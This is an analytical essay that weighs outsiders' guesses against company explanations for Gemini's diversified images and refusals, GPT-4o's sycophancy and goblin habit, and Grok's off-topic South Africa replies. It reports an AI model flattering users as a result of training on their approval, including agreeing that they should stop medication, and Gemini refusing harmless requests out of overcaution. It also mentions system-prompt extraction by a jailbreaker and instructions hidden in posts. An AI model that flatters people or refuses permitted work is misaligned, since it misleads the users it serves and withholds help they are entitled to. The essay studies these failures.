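Ars Technica reported on Thursday 22 February that Gemini "seems to do something similar" to OpenAI's system. The Decoder, also cautiously, compared Gemini that day with ChatGPT, which rewrites users' prompts. In Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, Casey Newton stated as fact that Gemini rewrote requests to make the pictures more diverse, and recalled seeing ChatGPT do this to his own prompts. None of them gave a probability, so their guesses can't be given Brier scores.

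Google said in its first statements, a day before these guesses, that Gemini was meant to show a wide range of people. The writers therefore get credit only for guessing the method, which Google had not mentioned.

### The evidence from users

The best-known evidence came from Alex Younger, an engineer who had asked Gemini to draw leprechauns. Gemini later replied that it had added words such as "diverse" or "inclusive" to his request, or specified ethnicities and genders. The Daily Wire's *Just When You Think The Google Gemini AI Story Can’t Get Any*, an opinion piece from that week, treated this as "incontrovertible proof".

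Gemini's description of its own workings was weak evidence, because a chatbot can produce a fluent description of how it works without having any record of it. Articles about OpenAI's method for diversifying images had been on the web since 2022, so Gemini could have learned from them what a diversity feature usually looks like. Ars Technica relied on a similar description posted on X, but wrote only that it was consistent with what was known about system prompts.

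Other observations are harder to explain as something the chatbot made up. When Robertson asked for a senator, Gemini introduced the pictures as "diverse US senators", although Robertson had not typed the word "diverse". At least one user reported pictures that contained Gemini's added terms as lettering. If that report is accurate, the terms reached the image model, regardless of whether the chatbot's statements about itself were reliable. A colleague of Robertson's asked for a German soldier from 1943 and got a set of pictures showing what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman, as one would expect if each picture had its own added term.

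Andrew Torba, who ran a competing AI platform, posted a more detailed explanation on X. He wrote that Google passed each request through a language model instructed to add diversity, then sent the edited text to the image model. Torba had no access to Google's systems either, but his description is close to what Google employees later told a reporter.

### Other technical explanations

Mitchell also suggested that Google might be choosing among finished pictures. Gemini could draw ten, rank them by skin tone and show the four with the darkest-skinned people. The Daily Wire's writer had assumed something like this but dropped the idea a day later, after seeing Younger's exchange.

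Ranking could explain why ordinary requests returned few white people. It explains the soldiers less well, because ranking software can only choose from images the model has already drawn. Image models tend to reproduce the most common associations in their data, so a model given only the words "1943 German soldier" would rarely draw an Asian woman. The model would have to draw many images for ranking to find one, whereas a rewritten prompt could specify an Asian woman directly.

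From the New World's *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism*, an undated newsletter article, blamed further training instead. It cited the sections on fine-tuning and on datasets about stereotypes in Google's technical paper on Gemini, and called the datasets "likely the direct cause". If Gemini's training was at fault, its written answers should have shown the same slant, and many users did complain about those. But the passage the article quotes from Google's paper is about measuring bias. Google's researchers wrote that their models scored close to 99% on most of these datasets and that the field needed better tests. A high score on a test does not show that Google trained the model on it. Also, the paper covers Gemini's language model, but a separate model, Imagen 2, drew the pictures.

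Several people mentioned unrepresentative training data. Safiya Umoja Noble, who studies bias in search engines at UCLA, told The Washington Post that these systems had learned from a lot of racist and sexist material. The Post had found that another image model, Stable Diffusion XL, showed only non-white people when asked for a person receiving social services, although 63% of American food stamp recipients were white. On its own, data skewed like that would produce white Founding Fathers, the opposite of what happened. It could still be an indirect cause, because it gave Google something to correct. Robertson proposed this on Wednesday, calling the pictures a possible overcorrection.

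One user who had posted the images of German soldiers came closest to the explanation Google later gave. The user wrote that showing diversity was good in certain cases, and that the "stupid move" was that Gemini did not do it "in a nuanced way".

### What Google said

Google's first statement came from Krawczyk on Wednesday. He acknowledged inaccuracies in some historical pictures and wrote that Google designed its image generation to reflect its users around the world. Google would keep doing this for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, but "historical contexts have more nuance to them" and it would "further tune" for that. The company's communications team posted a shorter message the same day, saying that showing a wide range of people was generally good but that Gemini was "missing the mark here".

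Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, again used a person walking a dog as an example of a request for which users may want a range of people. He named two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to vary the people it drew, without allowing for requests where variety was plainly wrong. Over time, the model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. He added that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group.

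Krawczyk had described the substance of the first fault two days earlier. The second was new and covers different complaints. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reported that Gemini had refused requests for white couples. A rule that adds variety to open requests would not cause these refusals, since the user has already said whom to draw. Newton had attributed the refusals to rewriting, so his guess differs from Google's account on this point.

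Raghavan never mentioned rewriting. He wrote that Google had "tuned" the feature, a word engineers may use for further training of a model but which can also mean any adjustment, including an edit to a prompt. The Associated Press called his post a partial explanation. In *The Gemini Incident Continues*, Zvi Mowshowitz called it "highly disingenuous" because it didn't explain what caused the refusals or how Google could have failed to notice them.

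Google's leaders later apologised but added little detail. On 27 February the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's responses had been "completely unacceptable", according to Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* quotes Sergey Brin, a co-founder, as saying in early March that "we definitely messed up on the image generation".

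Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, came closest to the subject. He recorded an interview for the podcast Hard Fork on the Wednesday, before the pause. Platformer advertised it as covering "why Gemini rewrites your prompts to show you more diversity", but that was the host's description and doesn't show that Hassabis confirmed the rewriting, even if he didn't dispute it. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast with Demis Hassabis* summarises his answer as a generic one, that Gemini should do what the user wants and that this was dumb.

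### An account from inside the company

*Google's Culture of Fear*, which Mike Solana published on his site Pirate Wires in early March, gave the most detailed description of the method, based on what unnamed employees close to the project had told him. They said that when a user asked for a picture, Gemini passed the request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite requests. "Show me an auto mechanic" became several descriptions, including an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls and an African American woman holding a wrench. The image model then drew them, with safety checks before and after.

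Google had trained the smaller model with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing power by training only a small set of numbers added to an existing model. A third language model generated the training examples from several pages of instructions about diversity. If this is right, Raghavan's "tuning" and the outsiders' "rewriting" may refer to the same thing, since Google would have tuned a model to rewrite requests.

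It would also make Younger's evidence look weaker. The chatbot that answered him was not the model that rewrote his request, and it may never have received the new wording, so its answer could have been right by chance.

Solana's article is openly hostile to Google. When it came out, rewriting had been the popular explanation for more than a week, so a source could have sounded well informed just by repeating it. The design his sources described also suited his political argument, since he took the use of three models to add diversity as a sign that diversity was central to the product. But the public guesses had not included a separate rewriter trained on another model's output, and that detail makes it somewhat more likely that his sources knew the system.

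The later account combines Raghavan's explanation of why the historical pictures were wrong, which is a bare company assertion, with a press report in which Solana's unnamed sources identified where the fault lay. The marks below apply only to the historical pictures, because neither Raghavan nor Solana's sources said which layer caused the refusals. The "specific change" mark also covers claims about whether anyone at Google had decided to keep white people out.

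| Source | Explanation | Layer | Mechanism | Specific change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krawczyk, 21 February | Design for a worldwide audience, with too little nuance for history | No claim | Partly right | No claim |
| User quoted by Robertson | Diversity applied without nuance | No claim | Partly right | No claim |
| Robertson | Overcorrection for biased data | No claim | Partly right | No claim |
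| Ars Technica | Hidden diversity terms added to requests | Right | Right | No claim |
| The Decoder | Rewriting like ChatGPT's | Right | Right | No claim |
| Platformer | Rewriting for diversity; a bug, not a policy | Right | Right | Undecided |
| Mitchell | Added terms, or ranking by skin tone | Partly right | Partly right | No claim |
| The Daily Wire | Rewriting, in order to remove white people | Right | Partly right | Undecided |
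| From the New World | Deliberately biased further training | Wrong | Wrong | Undecided |

If Solana's sources were mistaken, every "right" in the layer column would become "undecided", and so would the "wrong" for From the New World. Google Cloud's guide to its prompt rewriter shows that the company used prompt rewriting in its Imagen service for developers. That makes it more plausible that Gemini used it too, but doesn't show what Gemini did.

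### From method to motive

The Daily Wire correctly identified the layer but went much further, concluding that Google wanted a world "with as few white people as possible". Evidence that Gemini rewrote requests does not support that conclusion. A company might rewrite requests because its users live all over the world, because it fears bad press about stereotypes, or because its staff dislike white people. If each of these motives would lead to rewriting about equally often, learning that Gemini rewrote requests does not change their relative odds.

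The article's one checkable argument was that if Google had simply wanted diversity, at least one Viking or pope would have been white, yet there were no white people anywhere. But the set of soldiers that Robertson's colleague received included an apparently white man, and The Washington Post's reporter repeatedly got images of white people. These results fit poorly with a strict policy of excluding white people. Gemini's refusals of explicit requests for white couples are better evidence of such a policy, though the overcautious model Raghavan described would have refused them too.

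Others looked for a motive among the people who built the product. BGR's *Google Gemini Product Lead's Resurfaced Tweets May Explain The Chatbot's 'Forced Diversity'* pointed to Krawczyk's old posts, and The Daily Wire quoted several about white privilege and systemic racism. The posts show his views on American politics, but not who wrote the rewriter's instructions or how that person expected it to handle a request for a pope. Solana, who had strong reason to name a culprit, reported that none of the employees he spoke to could identify one.

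Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, at first accused Google of timidity and later blamed its culture. In *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), former employees also blamed the culture, saying the company put diversity ahead of excellence. They can speak about the culture they worked in, but that doesn't show that they knew what the Gemini team intended. Brookings noted that Meta's image generator also drew racially diverse Founding Fathers, so the mistake could happen without Google's particular culture.

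The evidence for a less sinister motive is somewhat better. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) summarised a WIRED article on how Google built its chatbots. Early versions of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, and of Gemini's image generator had produced crude racial stereotypes. Google's developers therefore had a real fault to correct when they tried to widen the range of people in its images. This supports the guess by Newton and Robertson that Google was compensating for its data.

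Google may still have been careless. Solana's sources said that colleagues had warned the team about "overdiversification" before the launch. If so, Google released the feature knowing that it diversified images too much, which is different from wanting that result or being surprised by it. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Newton on the day of the pause that the people doing this work probably lacked the time and resources to do it properly. Neither Google nor Solana's sources have said whether he was right.

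## ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 and its goblins in 2026

Google never publicly described how Gemini altered its users' requests. OpenAI published a detailed account of ChatGPT's flattery about a week after the April 2025 update that caused it, which makes the early guesses easier to check.

The update was a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April and finished the next day. The company expected the change to be fairly subtle and said little about what was new. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. Willison quoted a reply to someone who wanted to sell "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and, according to the user, also recommended putting $30,000 into it. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) said that when she asked for feedback on outlines, ChatGPT called her material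 "absolutely pivotal". Sean Goedecke's *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* mentioned more worrying cases, in which ChatGPT told people that they were prophets or that they were right to stop taking their medication.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X late on Sunday 27 April, about 48 hours after the company announced the upgrade, according to BGR. He wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and promised fixes that day and during the week. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous model on Monday. It published a short explanation on Tuesday 29 April and a much longer one on Friday 2 May.

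Altman's use of the plural is important because the flattery began before 25 April. Goedecke noted that people had been making fun of it for months. Ethan Mollick's *Personality and Persuasion* also describes a steady trend that the update amplified, with GPT-4o already far more flattering than o3, another OpenAI model. A complete explanation would therefore have to account for both a slow rise and a sudden jump, but most of the early guesses explained one better than the other.

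### The line about the user's vibe

On Monday 28 April, Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote on X that the company had released its first fix the night before. He said OpenAI had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had since found an antidote. Altman had blamed recent updates without saying what was wrong with them, so McLaughlin's post about the system prompt counts as the developer's first statement of a specific cause.

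Willison asked whether anyone had copies of the prompt from before and after the fix. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker who tricks models into revealing their instructions, had both. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows the two texts side by side. The older prompt included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The newer one had instructions to be warm and honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison presented the older text as the prompt that had caused the sycophancy, the usual technical term for this kind of flattery.

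It was reasonable to guess that the prompt caused the flattery. An employee had just blamed the prompt, and its wording fitted the behavior, since a model that matches the mood of someone excited about a bad idea will sound excited too. Similar guesses about Grok turned out to be right within a few weeks.

But the comparison used the wrong pair of prompts. To find out whether the prompt had caused the change, Willison needed the version from before the update of Thursday 24 April and the version that came with it. He instead compared the update's prompt with the one that replaced it on Sunday night. A prompt written to suppress flattery will contain new wording about flattery whether or not the previous prompt caused it, so the difference between the two doesn't show that the earlier prompt was to blame.

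Other observers then reported that the line about the user's vibe had been in the prompt for much longer. If so, it cannot explain the jump by itself, because it was there when ChatGPT behaved better. It may still have contributed, since a model with a stronger trained tendency to please might take the same instruction to match the user's tone further than its predecessor did. OpenAI has not said whether this happened.

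OpenAI edited the prompt first but still needed to withdraw the model, which is further evidence that the prompt was not the main cause.

Willison later added a correction to his post, writing that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase was not the cause. That is slightly stronger than what OpenAI published, because its detailed post never mentions the phrase. The correction is still reasonable, since OpenAI's post gives another cause and presents the prompt edit as a stopgap. According to the timestamps on Willison's page of posts tagged *sycophancy* (2026), he called the prompt change a temporary fix about three and a half days after his first post, which went up on Monday evening in California.

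In between, he had written about OpenAI's short explanation of 29 April, which he found "relatively thin". He wrote that OpenAI had not confirmed that removing the vibe line was part of the fix, but "in the absence of a denial" he had decided to believe it was. Read literally, his claim was about the fix and was probably right, but a reader could easily have taken it as further support for his mistaken claim about the cause.

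Goldman reported Pliny's comparison on 1 May but thought the problem probably had a deeper cause than a few words. She quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who had told her the day before the rollback that OpenAI had "trained and deployed a model" whose goals clearly differed from those the company wanted. He also warned that a model told not to flatter might learn to avoid only obvious flattery.

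### Training on users' approval

Goedecke posted his explanation on 28 April, the same day as McLaughlin's remark. He works at a company that builds AI tools and had no inside knowledge of OpenAI's training. He argued that flattery follows from the way companies turn a base model into a chatbot. He assumed the rewards in this training came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users approve of accurate and helpful answers, but they also approve of praise, so the training strengthens both.

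He thought competition made this worse. Companies try to rank highly in chatbot "arenas", where people see two anonymous replies and choose the one they prefer. A company that trains its model to win these votes is deliberately seeking approval, whereas the flattery from ordinary RLHF had been a side effect.

Both arguments explain the slow rise in flattery better than the jump in April. If OpenAI had been training on thumbs-up ratings for years, something else must have changed that month. Goedecke took what he called the most immediate reason from a post by Mikhail Parakhin, who had run Bing at Microsoft during the Sydney episode.

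Parakhin traced the flattery to memory, the feature that lets a chatbot carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. "When we were first shipping Memory", he wrote, the plan was to let people see and edit the profiles that the system kept of them. But people were "ridiculously sensitive" to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". He said that the profiles therefore had to be hidden, and that this led to "the extreme sycophancy RLHF", meaning training that deliberately made the model flatter users because candour upset them.

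Goedecke called this a shockingly open disclosure from an insider. But Parakhin had worked on Microsoft's chatbot, so his "we" may not have included anyone at OpenAI. He may have been describing what he saw at Microsoft and assuming that OpenAI had done the same. Goedecke also asked o3, which had access to memory but supposedly had not been trained to flatter, for honest criticism of his personality. Most of its criticism was about how he talked to chatbots, such as abruptly changing the subject. He was not very impressed, but acknowledged that the criticism might be more cutting for someone who used ChatGPT as a therapist. One mild answer from another model is little evidence for or against Parakhin's story.

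### The new reward

In its short post of 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also said it taught its models with signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That sentence reads like a description of normal practice, but someone who had just read Goedecke's post would have taken it as confirmation.

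In its more detailed post of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the April update had combined several changes, intended among other things to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

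For example, suppose a user asks for an opinion on a plan to open a café. Reply A points out that the rent is higher than the likely income. Reply B calls the plan brilliant. Three reward signals score each reply from 0 to 1. The main signal measures overall quality, the second predicts whether the user will click thumbs-up, and the third measures something on which the replies are equal, such as the use of up-to-date information.

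| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Third signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A (honest) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Reply B (flattering) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The total reward is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by a weight. The weights add up to 1, so adding a signal reduces the weight of the main one.

| Weights (main, thumbs, third) | Reply A | Reply B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Honest |
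| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.65 | 0.62 | Honest |
| 0.8, 0, 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.50 | Honest |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.62 | Flattering |

Adding the thumbs signal alone narrows the gap but leaves the honest reply (A) ahead. A also stays ahead when only the third signal is added. With both, the flattering reply (B) wins, although the third signal does not favour it. A's lead is 0.3 times the main weight minus 0.6 times the thumbs weight, so B wins when the thumbs weight is more than half the main weight. That happens in the last row, where the thumbs weight is the same as in the second row but the main weight has fallen from 0.7 to 0.5.

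OpenAI believed that its changes had looked harmless in separate tests but caused trouble together, and this is one way that can happen. The final lead is only 0.03, but training repeats the comparison over many prompts. If flattering replies usually score a little higher, the model gradually learns to flatter. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or scores.

Two days after OpenAI's detailed post, Lambert (2025) added technical detail about the reward model in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. A standard reward model learns from pairs of replies in which a person has chosen one over the other. OpenAI seemed to have trained one to predict ratings of single replies, which Lambert considered unusual but feasible. He suspected that this signal was too easy to over-optimise, so the chatbot could keep raising its score without giving better answers. People who give a single reply a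 thumbs-up also haven't seen the alternative.

Lambert also quoted the researcher John Schulman's remark that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Ratings in ChatGPT normally come from the person who asked the question. In the café example that person is the owner, who has a stake in the plan that a stranger comparing the two replies would not have.

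The same weakness helps to explain why OpenAI released the model. Before the launch, it tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, choices between replies and patterns of use. But the trial measured thumbs-up ratings, which had also been a reward in training, so a model that had learned to win them with praise would naturally do well. OpenAI's pre-release tests included none for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway.

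OpenAI offered this explanation only as an early assessment, and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have been the most direct test. The rollback suggests that the new model caused the problem, but it removed all the changes at once, so it cannot show whether the thumbs signal was responsible. The explanation also covers only the last of the "couple" of updates that Altman had blamed, and OpenAI returned users to the version before it. Whatever had made GPT-4o increasingly flattering in earlier months remains largely unexplained.

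### How much memory contributed

OpenAI's account partly supports the suspicion that memory was involved, but not enough to establish Parakhin's story. OpenAI said a change to how memory was handled was among the improvements that may have contributed. Separately, it had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy "in some cases", but had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

That fits a simple explanation, that stored information gives the model more to flatter. If ChatGPT has stored that a user is proud of a novel or worried about a divorce, it can aim its praise and agreement more precisely. Willison had been suspicious of memory because earlier conversations could influence new replies. He mentioned this only when he discussed OpenAI's detailed post, so it doesn't count as an early guess, but he rightly concluded that memory was a possible contributor rather than the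 definite cause.

Parakhin, however, had claimed that developers deliberately trained the model to flatter because memory had shown users unwelcome opinions about themselves. OpenAI wrote that the flattery was unintended, and its post contains nothing about hidden profiles. The evidence that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy does not support this part of his explanation.

Memory also makes such incidents harder to diagnose from outside. As Lambert pointed out, it can include stored facts, custom instructions and searches through past conversations, all of which differ between users. Two people may ask the same model the same question and get different amounts of flattery. Developers have trouble too, because they would need to invent test users with realistic histories to reproduce what ordinary people see.

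### Whether OpenAI wanted a flattering model

Some critics focused more on why OpenAI had wanted the reward signal than on the signal itself. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) quoted Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that the company was "optimizing for engagement". The story appeared after OpenAI's detailed post and does not date the remark, so the remark is not scored here as an early guess. In a later addition to his post, Goedecke likewise called the sycophancy of AI models "largely deliberate", meant to raise benchmark scores and keep users.

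Lambert disagreed. He was surprised by how many respected people in AI thought that OpenAI had made the change intentionally and reversed it only because of the backlash. He thought it was an ordinary error in training and testing. People who shape model behaviour at several companies had told him that they were not thinking about increasing engagement at all and worried more about when a model should refuse sensitive requests.

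Such people have an obvious reason to say so, and Lambert's conversations cannot settle what OpenAI's managers wanted. OpenAI looked at patterns of use when it tested updates, so engagement could affect which version it released, but it did not describe rewarding the model for keeping people talking. A company that trains a model on people's approval and then releases the version they approve of can end up with a model that flatters, even if nobody asked for one. Mowshowitz's phrase fairly describes where that process tends to lead, but the evidence that it describes OpenAI's intention is much weaker.

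### Marks for the guesses about GPT-4o

Outside explanations are marked here against OpenAI's later account, its post of 2 May. The marks for the layer are the firmest because the rollback supports them. The marks for the mechanism and the specific change depend on OpenAI's early assessment. Users had been posting examples since the weekend, so probably none of the outside explanations is a first-day guess. None came with a probability, so Brier scores can't be calculated.

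| Source | Explanation | Layer | Mechanism | Specific change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McLaughlin of OpenAI, 28 April | The system message at launch had unintended effects | Wrong | No claim | Wrong |
| Goedecke, 28 April | Training on approval, with extra flattery because of memory | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Parakhin, by 28 April | Deliberate training in flattery, because candid profiles upset users | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
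| Adler, before the rollback | Training gave the model goals OpenAI did not want | Right | No claim | No claim |
| Willison, 28 April in California | The instruction to match the user's vibe | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| OpenAI's short post, 29 April | Too much focus on short-term feedback | Right | Partly right | Partly right |

Goedecke did best of the outsiders. He explained that a model trained on users' approval learns to flatter them, which was the essential mechanism, a day before OpenAI wrote anything similar. He lost the last mark because he assumed that thumbs-up ratings had always been part of the training. The reward based on them was new, so it was a possible cause of the sudden change, which he had tried to explain with ChatGPT's memory feature. He acknowledged this in an update and called the novelty of the ratings the most interesting part of OpenAI's post.

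His assumption was natural. Willison was also surprised, because OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. The two OpenAI posts are also not easy to reconcile. Goedecke took the second to mean that OpenAI had never used the ratings in reinforcement learning before, but OpenAI wrote that the update introduced "an additional reward signal" based on them, which does not rule out earlier, less direct uses.

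Parakhin was partly right about the mechanism, because training had moved the model towards what users like to hear. His claim that the flattery was deliberate conflicts with OpenAI's statement that it was unintended, though only the company's word supports that statement. McLaughlin would be partly right about the layer if the launch prompt did add to the flattery. He was in a better position than Willison to know, but OpenAI did not repeat his explanation in either post.

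Willison's reasoning was better than his row in the table suggests. He followed an OpenAI employee in blaming the system prompt and added his own guess about which line was responsible, so the error started inside the company. Goedecke, who seems to have relied on general knowledge of how RLHF works, came closer to the cause than the people who had the leaked prompts.

### The goblins

A year later, a prompt again gave the public a clue to a habit learned in training. On 28 April 2026, WIRED reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had been instructed never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*. No dated outside explanation of the habit seems to have preceded OpenAI's own, dated 29 April, so there are no guesses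 to score. OpenAI had found that ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per reply as the rest. When OpenAI compared replies to the same tasks, the reward for sounding nerdy gave higher scores to those that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. Mentions also rose during training in replies without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thought the habit had spread partly because it reused the model's own replies, some of which mentioned goblins, as training examples. This is firmer evidence than OpenAI gave for the flattery, because it compared replies with and without the suspected causes. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had begun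 training before the company found the cause. OpenAI added the instruction to Codex because GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor.

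## Grok's off-topic replies about South Africa, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in off-topic replies. Platformer reported that the leading theory among outsiders was that an instruction had caused the problem, and xAI gave the same explanation the next evening. The goblin instruction in Codex, by contrast, was a patch for a habit that the model had learned in training.

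### From the edit to the statement

According to xAI, somebody changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May. It is less clear when users first noticed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, a journalist at The New York Times, with documenting the replies first. VentureBeat reported on 14 May that he had posted four screenshots in which Grok used variations of the same passage about farm attacks. According to 404 Media, the replies went on all afternoon. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) and SiliconANGLE's *XAI’s chatbot Grok just went on the fritz and couldn’t stop talking* (2025) both report that the problem had lasted a few days, but neither gives a dated example from before Wednesday.

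Grok often answered the question before changing the subject. When a user asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, Grok answered that it had done so twice since 2020, then added a paragraph beginning "Regarding 'white genocide' in South Africa". When asked to explain a post by the pope in terms of the video game Fortnite, Grok did so, then commented on the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* reports that CNBC got similar replies from several accounts, so the behaviour did not depend on one user's history.

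The off-topic replies stopped almost as quickly as they had started. Zeff (2025) reported on Wednesday, in *Grok is unpromptedly telling X users about South African ‘white genocide’*, that Grok already seemed to be answering more normally. At 9:51 p.m. New York time that day, SiliconANGLE wrote that xAI had given no explanation and seemed to be removing replies. xAI posted its statement on Thursday evening, about a day and a half after the edit.

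### The edit of February 2025

Many observers remembered an incident from February, when users found that a change to Grok's system prompt had stopped it from naming Musk and Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company blamed "an ex-OpenAI employee that hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and withdrew the instruction.

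If that account was true, one person could change Grok's answers for all users, and someone had already done so on a subject Musk cared about. This made a prompt edit a more plausible explanation for the replies in May.

But Grok did not fully return to its old answers after February. In April tests, it still avoided repeating its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had stayed the same. The Decoder took this as a sign that xAI might also be using further training or adjusting the probabilities of Grok's output. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about such methods.

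### Competing explanations

Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, gave 404 Media the simplest version of the prompt theory. He thought xAI was putting a block of text about "white genocide" in front of whatever users sent to Grok. He argued that a subtler change to the model itself would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer, whereas this change had clearly gone out "quickly and haphazardly". Even correcting a single false claim, such as that people should eat one stone a day, would be slow and technically difficult, he said.

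Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt. He said that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially when these contradict other instructions. He allowed that xAI might instead have fine-tuned Grok too heavily on new examples, so that it applied the new pattern everywhere, and that reinforcement learning could have had the same effect. He also raised the possibility that xAI had altered the model's internal activity, as Anthropic did in 2024 for a demonstration called Golden Gate Claude.

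For that demonstration, Anthropic found the "neurons" in Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them. The model then mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers. If a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

On 14 May, the programmer Kellogg (2025) thought xAI had used this method on Grok. In *Bluesky Thread*, five hours after his first post, he wrote that there was "no other reasonable explanation" for how obsessed Grok was with the topic. He wrote that xAI could use a set of texts about the topic to find the neurons that represented it, then boost those neurons or dampen the others. He added that this would take a day or two, which suited "Elon's whims".

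Landymore, in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*, reports that Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, had a more elaborate version of the prompt theory. Several of Grok's replies mentioned a "Post Analysis". Fraser suspected that a separate model with access to web and X searches wrote this analysis, and that Grok read it along with the user's question. xAI could have given its instruction to the separate model, in which case anyone who extracted Grok's own system prompt would find nothing suspicious.

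Other guesses were vaguer. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that the outbursts looked like the result of a "recently applied patch", but he didn't say which part of Grok he thought xAI had patched. Altman shared Graham's post, added that there were "many ways this could have happened" and then imitated Grok.

### Why an instruction was the best guess

The timing made further training a less likely cause, since Grok's behaviour changed within hours and recovered the same day. This evidence is not conclusive, because outsiders could see roughly when the change took effect but not how long it had taken to make. xAI could have prepared a retrained model weeks earlier and switched to it that morning.

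The image descriptions in Kellogg's thread, though not Kellogg himself, suggested faulty retrieval, meaning that Grok had fetched the wrong material. The unvarying topic was evidence against this. South Africa was in the news because the United States had just admitted 59 white South Africans as refugees, but a search for the history of HBO's name should not keep returning material about farm attacks. One commenter in a Hacker News discussion, copied by frontpage, blamed the system prompt because the model always receives it. The copy does not show whether the comment came before xAI's statement.

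People outside xAI could also have manipulated Grok, although no dated guess of that kind has turned up. Grok reads the posts it replies to, so a user could hide an instruction in one of them. That would explain odd replies in one thread but not in many unrelated ones. A hacker inside xAI's systems could have affected all of those threads by editing Grok's prompt, but the fault would still have been in the prompt.

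Under a video of a kitten playing with water, Grok wrote that the claim of white genocide in South Africa "lacks credible evidence". If xAI had trained Grok on texts that endorsed the claim, Grok should have endorsed it more often. The replies look more like the combined effect of an instruction to raise the subject and what Grok had learned about it in training. Grok's own statements that xAI had told it to accept the claim are weak evidence, since at least one of them cited a user's speculation on X.

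None of this rules out Kellogg's theory. Amplifying a topic inside the model can leave its stance on that topic unchanged, and a developer could switch the amplification on or off as quickly as they could change a prompt. Kellogg was right that Grok behaved much like Golden Gate Claude, but he overlooked that a clumsy prompt could produce the same behaviour.

When two causes are equally likely to produce the same evidence, the more common one is the better guess. Suppose, for illustration, that developers edit prompts 20 times as often as they amplify topics in this way, and that both methods are equally likely to produce replies like Grok's. Reading the replies would then leave the odds at 20 to 1 in favour of a prompt edit. Platformer noted that Anthropic's method was much more involved than editing a prompt, and xAI had used a prompt edit only three months earlier.

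A comparison with xAI's API might have helped. VentureBeat asked on Wednesday whether the fault appeared there too but had no answer.

Later experiments showed that a prompt could have caused the behaviour. According to The News Minute's *Grok’s ‘white genocide’ responses show how generative AI can be weaponized*, independent researchers got similar replies by adding text before their questions that told the model to treat the claims as true and to cite "Kill the Boer". The experiments don't show that xAI's prompt contained such text.

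### What xAI disclosed

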